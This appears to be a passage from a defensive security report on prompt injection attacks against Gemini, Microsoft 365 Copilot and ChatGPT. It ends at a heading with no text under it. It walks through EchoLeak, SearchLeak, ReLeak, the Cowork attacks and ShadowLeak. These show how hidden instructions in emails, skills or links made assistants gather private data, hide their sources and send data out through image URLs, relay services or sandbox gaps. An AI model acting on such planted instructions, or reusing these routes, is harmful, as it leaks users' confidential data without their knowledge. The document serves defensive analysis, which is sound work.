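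Miggo's attack also casts doubt on Nassi and colleagues' earlier estimate of how hard Gemini would be to attack once it had better defences. They expected an attacker to need specialist knowledge and computing power, but Miggo's attack relied on ordinary language and showed no sign of either. The attack isn't a direct test of their estimate, because Google's defences were not the exact set they had scored.

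An attack can disrupt Gemini's answers even when it is caught. Google explains on a help page for Workspace users that Gemini may leave out a suspicious item or decline to answer at all. Someone might therefore block a summary of the whole inbox by sending one obviously malicious email.

Link redaction is only partly deterministic. Software removes unsafe links regardless of what the model writes, but it first has to identify them using Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites. Safe Browsing may not yet flag an attacker's new website. An allowlist would block that site by default, but it would also block most of the links that people want to open.

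Gavish counts user confirmation as deterministic, which is correct if software determines when to ask for it. Google's published example of an action that requires confirmation is deleting a calendar event. In Miggo's attack, Gemini created an event without the user noticing, so creating one evidently did not require confirmation then. People who list risky actions by the damage they could do can easily leave out one that leaks data.

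The deterministic layer also includes quick fixes that block text matching a known attack. Ordinary software enforces these as well, but an attacker can get around them by rephrasing the attack. They protect users while Google retrains its classifiers, which takes longer.

Tool chaining policies come closest to a rule about combining private data, untrusted input and outbound action. A strict policy could stop Gemini from using any other tool once it has read an outsider's text, whatever that text contains. But it would also stop Gemini from adding a flight to the calendar after reading the airline's confirmation email. Google does not say in either post how strict its policies are, so it is hard to tell how much of Gemini's protection comes from them.

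It is also hard to tell how well the layers work together. Gavish writes that model hardening has lowered the success rate of attacks, but gives no rate. The update's only figure is a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic attack data, which measures Google's effort. Researchers seldom publish their failed attacks, so the public evidence consists mostly of successful ones and makes the defences look worse than they are.

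### Accepting invitations only from known senders

All of these layers deal with a stranger's text after it has arrived, but a Google Calendar setting can keep it off the calendar. Google introduced the setting in July 2022 as a spam measure, in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar*. With it on, an invitation appears automatically only if its sender is in the user's organisation or contacts, or has interacted with the user before. Other invitations appear only once the user accepts them. A stricter option, described in Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, keeps every invitation off the calendar until the user responds to the email.

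The known-senders setting blocks the simplest version of the attack, because it keeps a stranger's event off the calendar, so Gemini won't fetch it when the user asks about the day. More people may have this protection now than when Nassi and colleagues did their study. They expected most users to keep the default setting, which they treated as permissive. According to Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, the default is now to add events automatically only from people the user has dealt with before.

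The filter makes first contact slower. Calendly, an online booking service, warns that someone booking for the first time may have to confirm the event before it shows up on their calendar. GoodTime, which makes software for scheduling job interviews, advises recruiters to have candidates click a button marked "I know the sender". A candidate who doesn't realise this is necessary could ask Gemini about tomorrow's schedule and get an answer that leaves out the interview. Google also warns that the setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which Nassi and colleagues think could deter people from using the setting.

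The candidate wants to accept one interview, but that click also lets Calendar automatically add all later invitations from the same address. An attacker posing as a recruiter could send a harmless invitation first and a malicious one the following week. The attacker could also get the candidate to reply to a friendly email, since any earlier interaction may be enough for Calendar to treat a sender as known.

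Even without the click, the stranger's text reaches the user's account. When Calendar holds back an event, the invitation stays in the inbox as an email, and Gemini reads it there if the user asks for a summary of unread mail. The researchers' attacks through email subject lines did not need the calendar. To keep strangers' text out of Gemini's input, the user would also have to filter the mailbox the same way, like the version of Meta's Email-Bot that reads only trusted senders, and exclude documents shared by outsiders. Filtering only the mailbox would still let strangers' text in through the calendar, as Zorz's quarantined invitations show.

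Known senders can be attackers. Nassi and colleagues give the examples of a spouse or boss who wants to know where the user is, and a former friend planning a burglary. The setting treats everyone in the user's organisation as known, so it would not stop a colleague, or a stranger who had taken over a colleague's account, from carrying out Miggo's attack.

A colleague can also pass on an injection unintentionally. Suppose a conference organiser sends an invitation with a hidden instruction in the description, and someone in the sales team copies the description into a new event for the whole team. The organiser's text is now on every team member's calendar under a trusted colleague's name. The filter checks who sent the event but has no record of who wrote its description.

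Software could instead filter by field, giving Gemini only the start and end times of events created outside the organisation and withholding their titles and descriptions. An outsider's text would still get through if a colleague copied it into their own event, but an outsider's own invitation could no longer carry instructions to Gemini, whether or not the sender was known. Gemini could still tell the user whether they are free on Saturday, but not what the three o'clock meeting with a new client is about.

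## Microsoft 365 Copilot from EchoLeak to ReLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Microsoft could hide outsiders' text from it, much as a calendar assistant could read only the start and end times of outside events, but then users couldn't ask it about their mail. Microsoft has instead kept private data, untrusted input and outbound action together. It has tried to detect malicious text and has blocked ways to send stolen data out as researchers reported them, but researchers kept finding more between June 2025 and December 2026.

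### How an unread email gets into an answer

To answer a question, Copilot supplements the model's training with the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, the web, and anything the user attaches, a process Microsoft calls grounding. Ordinary search software finds this material using an index that matches text by meaning as well as by wording. According to Microsoft, the software then appends what it finds to the user's prompt.

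Suppose the purchasing manager asks Copilot for the highest price the company would pay for a new valve. The search might return the private spreadsheet, a chat with the finance department and a few emails about valves, one of them from a stranger. All of this goes into the same context window. The manager doesn't need to have opened the stranger's email, because the search also covers unread messages.

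Copilot can retrieve only what the user has permission to read. This stops employees from using it to read each other's files, but it doesn't keep out a stranger's email, because the recipient has permission to read it no matter who wrote it.

An attacker can't know what the manager will ask, but can prepare for many questions at once. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a long email in which each section is presented as a guide to a different workplace topic, such as onboarding or leave, and repeats the same instructions. Such an index typically splits a long text into chunks and places each one near others on similar subjects, so an email that covers many subjects is close to many possible questions. Microsoft doesn't publish how its search index works, so the researchers were partly guessing, but Copilot did retrieve their email when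 they asked about various topics.

### EchoLeak step by step

Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and disclosed it publicly on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email on its own at that time. The attacker therefore needed another way to get data out, and also had to get past several defences.

The first was a classifier that screens incoming content for prompt injection. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI, so the message looked like ordinary business email.

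Once Copilot retrieved the email, the instructions made it pick out the most sensitive information in its context window and add it to a link's address. If the user clicked the link, the attacker could read the data in the linked site's logs.

Copilot's software was supposed to remove external links from answers. But its filter recognised only the most common notation for links in Markdown, the simple formatting language Copilot used to write its answers. The researchers got a link past the filter by using a less common notation, and the attack worked if the user clicked the link.

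They then replaced the link with an image. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, so the user no longer had to click anything. The filter had the same gap for images as for links.

The last defence was a content security policy, an allowlist that tells the browser which sites a page may load images from. The attacker's server was not on the list, but most of the roughly thirty entries were Microsoft's, and some Microsoft services will fetch a page from elsewhere on request. The researchers found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that didn't require this. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address.

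The email also told its recipient not to refer to it, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

The attacker could take anything in the context window, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched. That probably includes the material the user was working on, though it isn't the whole mailbox.

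Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The Next Web gives the vulnerability's severity as 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected.

Ravia traces the underlying fault to letting an email from outside the organisation make the model use data from inside it. He wants software to treat that as a violation in its own right. David C's similar rule would lower the assistant's privileges to those of the email's sender. Reddy and Gujral propose keeping external email out of prompts that contain internal documents, or at least tagging it as text the model should not obey.

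Tags are the weaker option, because the models that Ye and colleagues studied readily mistook tool output for the user's words. Full separation would have stopped EchoLeak, but the manager could no longer ask Copilot to compare a supplier's offer with the budget. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that separation loses some relevant information. They also report that Microsoft's patches added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts, so customers can choose to remove untrusted input there.

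### What Microsoft relies on

In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) set out its defences against injections hidden in content. It hardens the model's standing instructions and uses Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart. A detection tool, Prompt Shields, scans for attacks. To limit the damage from those that get through, Microsoft relies on data access controls, user consent, and "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods".

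In separate guidance, Microsoft advises organisations to assume that such injections are inevitable and to design systems that contain them. This is sound advice, but it relies heavily on the last of the defences. Once an injection succeeds, the data is safe only if it has no way out, and blocking the known routes doesn't protect against one that nobody has reported yet.

Before EchoLeak, Microsoft knew that links and images could carry data out and had written software to stop both. The researchers bypassed that software using only a different notation for both and a Microsoft service that would pass on their request.

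### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

Microsoft was offering Copilot Cowork as a preview in May 2026. *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide from the security firm PromptArmor, describes it as an agent that runs in an isolated cloud environment, acts with the user's identity, and drafts and sends email. Cowork runs largely on Anthropic's Claude models.

Microsoft relied mainly on human approval to control what Cowork sent. Its documentation said that Cowork asks permission before actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Cowork sends messages addressed to the user without asking, and that users have no setting to change this. This exception looks harmless because the user is the only recipient.

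The researchers put an injection in a skill, a file of instructions that teaches an agent a particular task. People often find skills online and upload them. In the test, the user asked Cowork to review the week's work, which activated the skill. The injection made Cowork get links that let anyone download the user's files without signing in. Cowork then put those links into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened Teams, the images loaded, which sent the links to the attacker.

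The injection took up 5 of the skill's 81 lines and worked in all five trials. It also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7 instead of letting Cowork choose between that model and a smaller one. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly for recent documents, so the attacker got more of them. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that choosing the stronger model did not protect against this attack.

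Requiring approval for these messages too might not have helped much. PromptArmor found that Cowork's record of its actions never displayed the malicious part of the message, even when the user clicked on the entry. An approval request showing the same information would have given the user no reason to refuse. The weekly review is also an obvious task to schedule, and if it ran on a schedule, nobody would be there to approve anything.

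PromptArmor presented this as a risk of the design, not a specific bug, and gave it no severity rating. As a workaround, it suggested that administrators block downloads from SharePoint. The block is meant to restrict the agent, but it affects every employee who uses those files. They can open the files only in a browser, not in the Word or Excel desktop apps, and can't download, print or sync them.

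A second flaw in Cowork was more clearly a bug. The environment where Cowork runs code is supposed to have no access to untrusted sites, but a service outside it copies files in and out. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, that service accepted a web address for the file to copy and requested any address it received. A malicious script in a skill could use it to fetch commands from an attacker and send back the results, including the user's mail. Pressing the stop button didn't end the attack, because the script kept running in the background.

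Once Cowork had started the script, the attack did not need to fool a model, so this version was closer to ordinary malware than to prompt injection. However, a prompt injection could have used the same outbound route. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it.

### SearchLeak and other attacks that start from a link

EchoLeak and the Cowork attacks start from content that the assistant reads during another task. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack by the security firm Varonis that starts when the victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own site.

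A link to Copilot's search page for businesses can include a search query in its web address. Copilot treated that text as a prompt and ran it immediately. An attacker could send the link by email, Teams or WhatsApp, and tools that block phishing sites were unlikely to stop it because the site was genuine. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox and put the subject line of an email into the address of an image. Subject lines often contain sign-in codes, so a single subject line may be enough to get into an account.

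Microsoft's software neutralised images in Copilot's answers, but only once an answer was complete. Copilot displays its answer while still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the software neutralised it. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches pictures from any address it is given, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server, much as Teams had in EchoLeak.

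The two attacks start differently, though. In EchoLeak, the model treated a stranger's text as an instruction. SearchLeak put the stranger's text where the user's own request goes, so even a model that never followed instructions in emails would have followed it. Keeping strangers' mail out of Copilot's index would not have helped either.

This entry point is also much easier to close. The page could fill in the query and wait for the user to press Enter, which would add one keystroke and give the user a chance to read the query first. An assistant that has to read incoming mail has no equally easy way to close the entry point EchoLeak used.

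Varonis had already used the same entry point in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. The Next Web reports that Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026, but that the technique still worked against the business search page. Varonis, in an account republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, calls Reprompt fundamentally different from EchoLeak because the victim doesn't have to type a prompt. A third Varonis attack, CoSnitch, combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, and Microsoft patched it by August 2026.

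Teaching employees to be careful with links gives some protection against these three attacks, but not against EchoLeak, in which the victim only asked Copilot an ordinary question.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, its highest severity category, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives CVSS scores of only 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the difference between the two scores to whether the attack requires user interaction. Microsoft's lower score seems more accurate because the victim has to click. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026), a copy of the vulnerability record, lists an official fix and gives Microsoft's exploitation status as "Not Exploited".

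### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the lab disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click attacks that use emails to steal data, and places them one year after EchoLeak.

All three begin as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when the user asks an ordinary work question. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) adds that the victim didn't have to approve any permissions, so Microsoft's consent steps gave no protection. The attacks differ in how they send the data out, as Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

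One used an image whose address contained the data, and Bing again passed the request to the attacker. Bing was on the list of permitted image sites that Aim Labs published in 2025, and Varonis had shown in June 2026 how to send data through it. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026, after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, so the fix had left at least one way to send data through Bing.

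Another method used Copilot's ability to save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. The injected instructions made Copilot save a file containing a link whose address included confidential data. The data left the organisation when Microsoft's own background processing later accessed the file.

The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in a sandbox that should have no network connection. The researchers got around the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. The lesson for developers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), is that a documented block on outgoing traffic did not hold.

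The table sets these attacks beside the earlier ones.

| Attack | Entry | Exit | Severity | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image, through Teams | CVSS 9.3 | May 2025 | None; Microsoft says no customers affected |
| Cowork, messages to oneself | Skill file | Images in the user's own messages | No rating given | Workaround: block file downloads | None reported |
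| Cowork, sandbox | Script in a skill | File-copying service | No rating given | August 2026 | None reported |
| SearchLeak | Crafted link | Image, through Bing | Critical; CVSS 6.5 or 7.5 | By June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ReLeak, image | Email | Image, through Bing | No rating reported | 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, file | Email | Link in a saved document | No rating reported | 11 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
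| ReLeak, code | Email | Code interpreter | Critical; CVSS 8.6 | 17 September 2026 | None known to Cato |

Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells products that protect AI systems, but the evidence on detection supports it. Microsoft's protections against injection missed the EchoLeak email in 2025 and failed to block any of the three attacks in 2026.

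Microsoft describes the trend more favourably. In a post about a different kind of manipulation, it writes that it keeps adding protections to Copilot and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce the reported behaviour. Both accounts can be true, because blocking a reported attack doesn't prevent new ones.

### When reading is also sending

Judged by its tools alone, Copilot in early 2025 might have seemed to have only two of the three ingredients. It read private files and strangers' mail, but it couldn't send email. By that measure, it would have satisfied Meta's Rule of Two and resembled the read-only agent that Fowler describes.

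The count would have been wrong because the page displaying Copilot's answers loaded images, so showing an answer was enough to send data out. The plain text file in Fowler's example doesn't have this problem.

In most of these attacks, the model only wrote text, and another program contacted the attacker while handling it. In EchoLeak, a browser and then Teams did this, and in one of the ReLeak attacks it was a background service that processed documents. To find out whether an assistant can act outside the session, a designer therefore has to check every program that handles its output, including programs that other teams built for other purposes. For example, a Teams service that fetches web content is reasonable on its own, but it becomes a risk if an attacker can make an assistant write the addresses it fetches.

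The saved document is also a problem for a rule that applies to each session separately. The session in which Copilot read the malicious email might have ended before anything left the company. In that case, software that blocked all outside access only during that session would not have stopped the leak.

The allowlists failed because they permitted sites regardless of what those sites would do. Teams and Bing are trustworthy in that Microsoft runs them, but both would forward a request to anyone. Anthropic's Claude Cowork had a similar problem because its allowlist included a site to which an attacker could have files uploaded. Taler recommends reviewing allowlists for any site that fetches user-supplied addresses, and neutralising dangerous output as it is displayed instead of afterwards. Such a review would probably have identified the routes through Teams and Bing before an attacker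 used them.

### Patched, with no known victims

Microsoft can reply that outside researchers found these flaws and reported them privately, and that nobody is known to have lost data through the ones it patched. Many kinds of software have a worse record. Microsoft also fixes Copilot on its own servers, so every customer gets the repair at once, whereas companies can take months to update a program on their own computers.

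The attacks were also hard to build. EchoLeak needed gaps in the classifier, the link filter and the image policy, and closing any one of them would have stopped the zero-click version. Taler says that SearchLeak also needed all three of its flaws. An attacker who wants a company's files can often get them more easily by sending an employee a fake sign-in page.

The lack of known victims may prove little, because an attack would have been hard to notice. An employee would have had no malicious attachment or suspicious click to report, and the attacker could keep the email out of Copilot's list of sources. A company monitoring its own network would have seen a browser load an image from Teams or Bing, which is routine. When the leak came from the code interpreter or the document service, the traffic didn't pass through the company's network.

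Microsoft is in a much better position to check for exploitation, since it runs the services that passed the data on and can search their records, so its statement that EchoLeak affected no customers deserves some weight. For ReLeak, the assurance comes from Cato, which can say only that it knows of no exploitation. A headline summary in Faisal's article attributes to Microsoft the stronger claim that no customers were affected, but the body of the article contains only Cato's weaker claim.

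Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, about five to fix Reprompt, and at least twelve weeks to fix the image route in ReLeak. Anyone else who found one of these flaws could have exploited it until it was fixed, including before a researcher reported it.

So probably few or no companies lost data this way, but we can infer little from that about the next flaw. Three security firms found all the exits in the table within about two years, and Cato points out that the newer ones came with new features, because attackers could use Copilot's new abilities to write files and run code to get data out. A company that adopts Copilot relies on researchers to find each new exit before criminals do.

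Microsoft could instead close outbound routes for data before anyone reports them. Willison has argued that this reduces usefulness less than removing private data or untrusted input, and he is probably right about the version of Copilot that answers questions. Copilot could show plain text with no outside images, leave links out of the files it saves, and run code with no network access. Users would lose pictures and clickable sources, but they could still ask what the company would pay for a valve. OpenAI offers something similar for ChatGPT as an optional setting called Lockdown Mode.

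Copilot Cowork would lose far more if Microsoft blocked outbound actions, because people use it to send email and post messages.

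## ChatGPT with and without Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode blocks most of the ways a ChatGPT conversation can send data out, but ChatGPT can still read private files and text from strangers. It is the clearest case of a major vendor cutting outbound action. The setting is optional, though, and about a month after offering it to personal accounts, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent with many more ways to send data out than the ordinary chat product.

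### The ShadowLeak attack on deep research

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail, so one request can cover both the mailbox and the web. In *ShadowLeak*, the security firm Radware describes how it used one email to steal personal data from a connected mailbox.

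In the test, the user asked for deep research on the day's emails about taking on a new employee. The inbox held a genuine message with the employee's name and home address, and an email from the attacker. The attacker's email looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring but contained instructions that formatting can hide from a human reader. The agent read both messages, then opened a page on the attacker's server using a web address that contained the employee's details, without the user seeing or approving it.

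The agent refused when the email plainly asked it to send the data outside, and again when the email presented this as the user's own wish. Once the researchers had persuaded it to try, the request often failed, or the agent left the data out. The model displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers see what was going wrong. In the version of the attack that worked, the agent encoded the data first, so the software handling the request received what looked like a meaningless string.

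Radware reports a 100% success rate for this version in repeated tests. OpenAI later published what appears to be the same email and reported that it worked 50% of the time in testing. Radware had several variants, which may explain the difference. Either rate is high enough to be useful to an attacker.

In EchoLeak, the victim's browser helped send the data out, whereas ShadowLeak used the agent's browsing tool to send it directly from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer could not see or block the request. According to Radware, ChatGPT displayed images only from a limited set of sites, which restricted one route for sending data out, but the researchers found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

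Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. Radware made it public on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. Radware expects the same pattern to work through other connected sources, such as shared files, calendar invitations and Teams messages.

### The default check on links

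OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a defence against this kind of leak. OpenAI decided that an allowlist of reputable sites would not be enough, because many such sites redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

ChatGPT instead checks whether the exact address is already public. A separate crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, records addresses it finds on the open web. The agent can automatically open an address on that record. For other addresses, ChatGPT either tries a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. An address built from an employee's personal details would not be on the record, so the check should catch a request like the one in ShadowLeak. By March 2026, OpenAI was applying the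 same mechanism to searches and page visits in deep research.

The check also stops some useful links. In an example from OpenAI, a link to a car search service reveals to the service that the user lives in London. The user may be glad to share that, but software can't determine this, so the user has to confirm. Some sites opt out of being catalogued by OpenAI, and ChatGPT then requires confirmation for every link to them.

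OpenAI promises only that this check will keep the agent from quietly leaking user data through the address itself. Even that holds only if the choice of public address reveals nothing. If a site had a separate public page for each possible answer to a question, its owner could learn the answer by seeing which page the agent opened. Willison describes a comparable rule for Anthropic's Claude, based on where the assistant got the address.

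OpenAI says most attacks don't reach the link check because the model doesn't follow them. For the rest, the user may have to decide whether an unfamiliar address is safe. Lockdown Mode removes many of those decisions by turning off the features that would require them.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February for organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. In June, OpenAI began rolling it out to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

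Lockdown Mode sets deterministic limits by disabling some tools and restricting others. The table below draws on OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*. The last column gives the most obvious leak that each restriction prevents.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Leak it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | A request to the attacker's site |
| Images from the web | No retrieval; responses may show no images | An image address containing data, as in EchoLeak |
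| Deep research | Off | A page opened during research, as in ShadowLeak |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT acts on websites | Off | Data typed into a form |
| Code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access, even with the user's approval | A request made by the code |
| File downloads for analysis | Off | A download address containing data |
| Live access to apps, on personal and small business accounts | Off where it conflicts with the mode's protections | Search terms sent to an outside service |
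| Write actions in apps, on the same accounts | Off where they conflict with the mode's protections | A message, event or comment that others can see |

In Lockdown Mode, users can still upload files, generate images and share conversations, and ChatGPT keeps its memory of earlier chats. The model therefore still has access to private data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful.

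In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only pages already stored on OpenAI's network. Suppose the purchasing manager has uploaded the spreadsheet with the price ceiling and asks ChatGPT to compare valve makers. One maker's page contains a hidden instruction to open an address that includes the ceiling. Ordinarily, opening that address would send a request containing the ceiling to the attacker's server. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT only checks for a stored copy of the page, and the attacker receives nothing because there isn't one.

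This works only if the store doesn't fetch missing pages on request. If it did, it would pass the data on, much as Bing did for Copilot. OpenAI says that no live requests leave its network when ChatGPT browses in this mode.

Lockdown Mode protects the price ceiling, but ChatGPT still reads the hidden instruction in the stored copy of the valve maker's page. That instruction could distort the purchasing decision by making ChatGPT praise the maker's valves or misstate a rival's price. OpenAI warns that an injection in an uploaded file can also still lead to a wrong answer.

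Stored pages can also be out of date, and some searches return little or nothing. Outdated pages hardly matter for a company's history, but they can't be used to check today's flight prices. In exchange, ChatGPT can read private files first and search afterwards, because the search sends nothing to outside sites. The order of those steps mattered under Meta's Rule of Two, but it doesn't here.

### Ranking app actions by who can see the result

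Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off apps in managed workspaces, the accounts that an organisation's administrators control. OpenAI's reason is that some critical work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps, and which actions within each app, are available to members in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI gives them this ranking:

| Risk | Type of access | OpenAI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reading or writing through an untrusted app | Enable only apps you trust |
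| High | Writing through a trusted app when many people, or unknown people, may see the result | Avoid |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app when few people can see the result | Enable only if all of them are trusted |
| Medium | Reading through a trusted app | Use with caution |
| Medium | Searching an index that administrators manage | Use with caution |

Reading data through an untrusted app ranks as high risk, even though it changes nothing, because ChatGPT has to send the app a query to search it. An injected instruction could put private data into that query, and whoever runs the app could then read it.

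A write action can pass data to anyone who can see what it changed. If ChatGPT adds the company's price ceiling to a spreadsheet that the supplier can open, the supplier can see the company's limit. The same edit gives an attacker nothing if only the manager can open the spreadsheet. The app and the action are identical in both cases, so an administrator can't judge the risk from a permission called "edit spreadsheets". Miggo's attack on Gemini exposed data through a write action, because other people could see the calendar event that Gemini created.

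OpenAI advises against enabling a write action unless administrators can confirm that its effect is hidden from an attacker. This is hard to confirm, because someone may share a folder more widely after the administrator has approved it, or an attacker may take over a trusted colleague's account. Email to an outsider can never meet the condition, because the outsider is meant to read it. Administrators who follow the advice therefore cannot let ChatGPT answer suppliers by itself.

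Searching an index makes fewer live requests to outside services because the index already holds a copy of the data. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* summarised OpenAI's guidance as treating such synced sources as lower risk. OpenAI's current page ranks them as medium risk and warns that they can still expose sensitive information. Like reading through a trusted app, searching a synced source offers little opportunity to send data out but gives access to plenty of data worth stealing, which matters if the data can leave some other way.

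### Three office requests in Lockdown Mode

The supplier wants to know next quarter's order. On a personal account, ChatGPT's live access to the mailbox is likely to be off, so the purchasing manager pastes in the supplier's email and uploads the spreadsheet. ChatGPT finds the figure and drafts a reply, which the manager copies into an email and sends. In a managed workspace, an administrator can let ChatGPT read the company's mail and files, so it can find the email and the spreadsheet itself, but the manager still has to send the reply. In both cases, the manager has to check that the draft doesn't reveal the price ceiling before sending it.

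Lockdown Mode does less harm to a briefing on tomorrow's visitor. The user supplies the visitor's name and perhaps some old correspondence, or ChatGPT finds them if the workspace allows it to read the calendar and mailbox. ChatGPT then adds what it finds in stored web pages. Because those pages may be out of date, the briefing might miss that the visitor changed jobs last week. For most meetings, that is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of safely combining private emails with web research.

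Lockdown Mode is least suited to arranging a meeting with someone outside the organisation. ChatGPT can suggest times from a calendar it has permission to read or from free slots the user types in. But proposing those times requires sending a message, and the invitation is a write action whose result an outsider will see. The user therefore has to relay every proposal and counter-proposal between ChatGPT and the other person, and may well find it quicker to arrange the meeting without ChatGPT.

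The division of labour is close to that of Fowler's read-only email agent, which drafts but never sends. ChatGPT has the advantage of a stored copy of part of the web, but on a personal account the user must first find the relevant emails and files, which is often the tedious part of the job.

### The gaps that remain

OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will stop every leak, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks.

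Lockdown Mode does not cover Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which keeps its existing network access. An employee could work on a confidential file in ChatGPT, then open it in Codex to run some analysis, and lose the protection without changing any settings.

A user with a personal account can also turn the mode off for one chat, using a label beside the message box. This is better than making people turn it off everywhere, since they might forget to turn it back on. But users are most likely to turn it off when it has just blocked something they wanted. By then, the chat may contain both a private file and a page with a hidden instruction, and restoring live access would let ChatGPT follow the instruction and send the file out. The instruction could even make ChatGPT tell the user that it can't finish the task with the mode on. Starting a new chat without the private file would be safer.

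In managed workspaces, administrators apply Lockdown Mode through a role, and its restrictions hold even if another of the member's roles permits the blocked feature. To restore access, a workspace owner has to remove the member from the Lockdown Mode role.

A flaw elsewhere in the product can also defeat the restrictions. The security firm Check Point found a way round Lockdown Mode through another feature of the app, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

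### Who the mode is for

At launch, OpenAI said Lockdown Mode was for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it. On its current help page, OpenAI describes a broader group, people and organisations that handle sensitive data, but still says the mode is "not intended for everyone". Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has also said it is not meant for everyone, though he considers the loss of features worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are or what they work on.

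This is reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals or practise Spanish, who would give up deep research to protect very little. It is less convincing for people who connect a work mailbox, since almost any work mailbox contains sensitive data. Radware's imagined victim was someone with a question about a new employee, not an executive at a prominent organisation. Attackers can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost, so they don't need to single out anyone important.

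Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because it restricts the ways data can leave ChatGPT, and does so with ordinary software instead of another AI model that an attacker might fool. He also concluded that if users need an extra setting for strong protection, ChatGPT without it can't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

Willison's inference doesn't show that the default settings are weak against ordinary attacks. A company can offer a more protected version of a product without implying that the standard version is dangerous. But OpenAI's announcement largely supports Willison. In it, OpenAI says that some features with network access carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, and that users should be able to decide whether to accept those risks.

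To help with that decision, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels in the same announcement. They mark certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. For example, when a developer gives Codex internet access, the settings screen shows the label with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that better safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use.

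A label does not restrict what a feature can do. It probably helps a developer choosing which websites Codex may contact, because the developer can limit them on the same screen. It is less useful to an office worker who needs a feature to finish a task and cannot estimate how likely an attack is.

### ChatGPT Work

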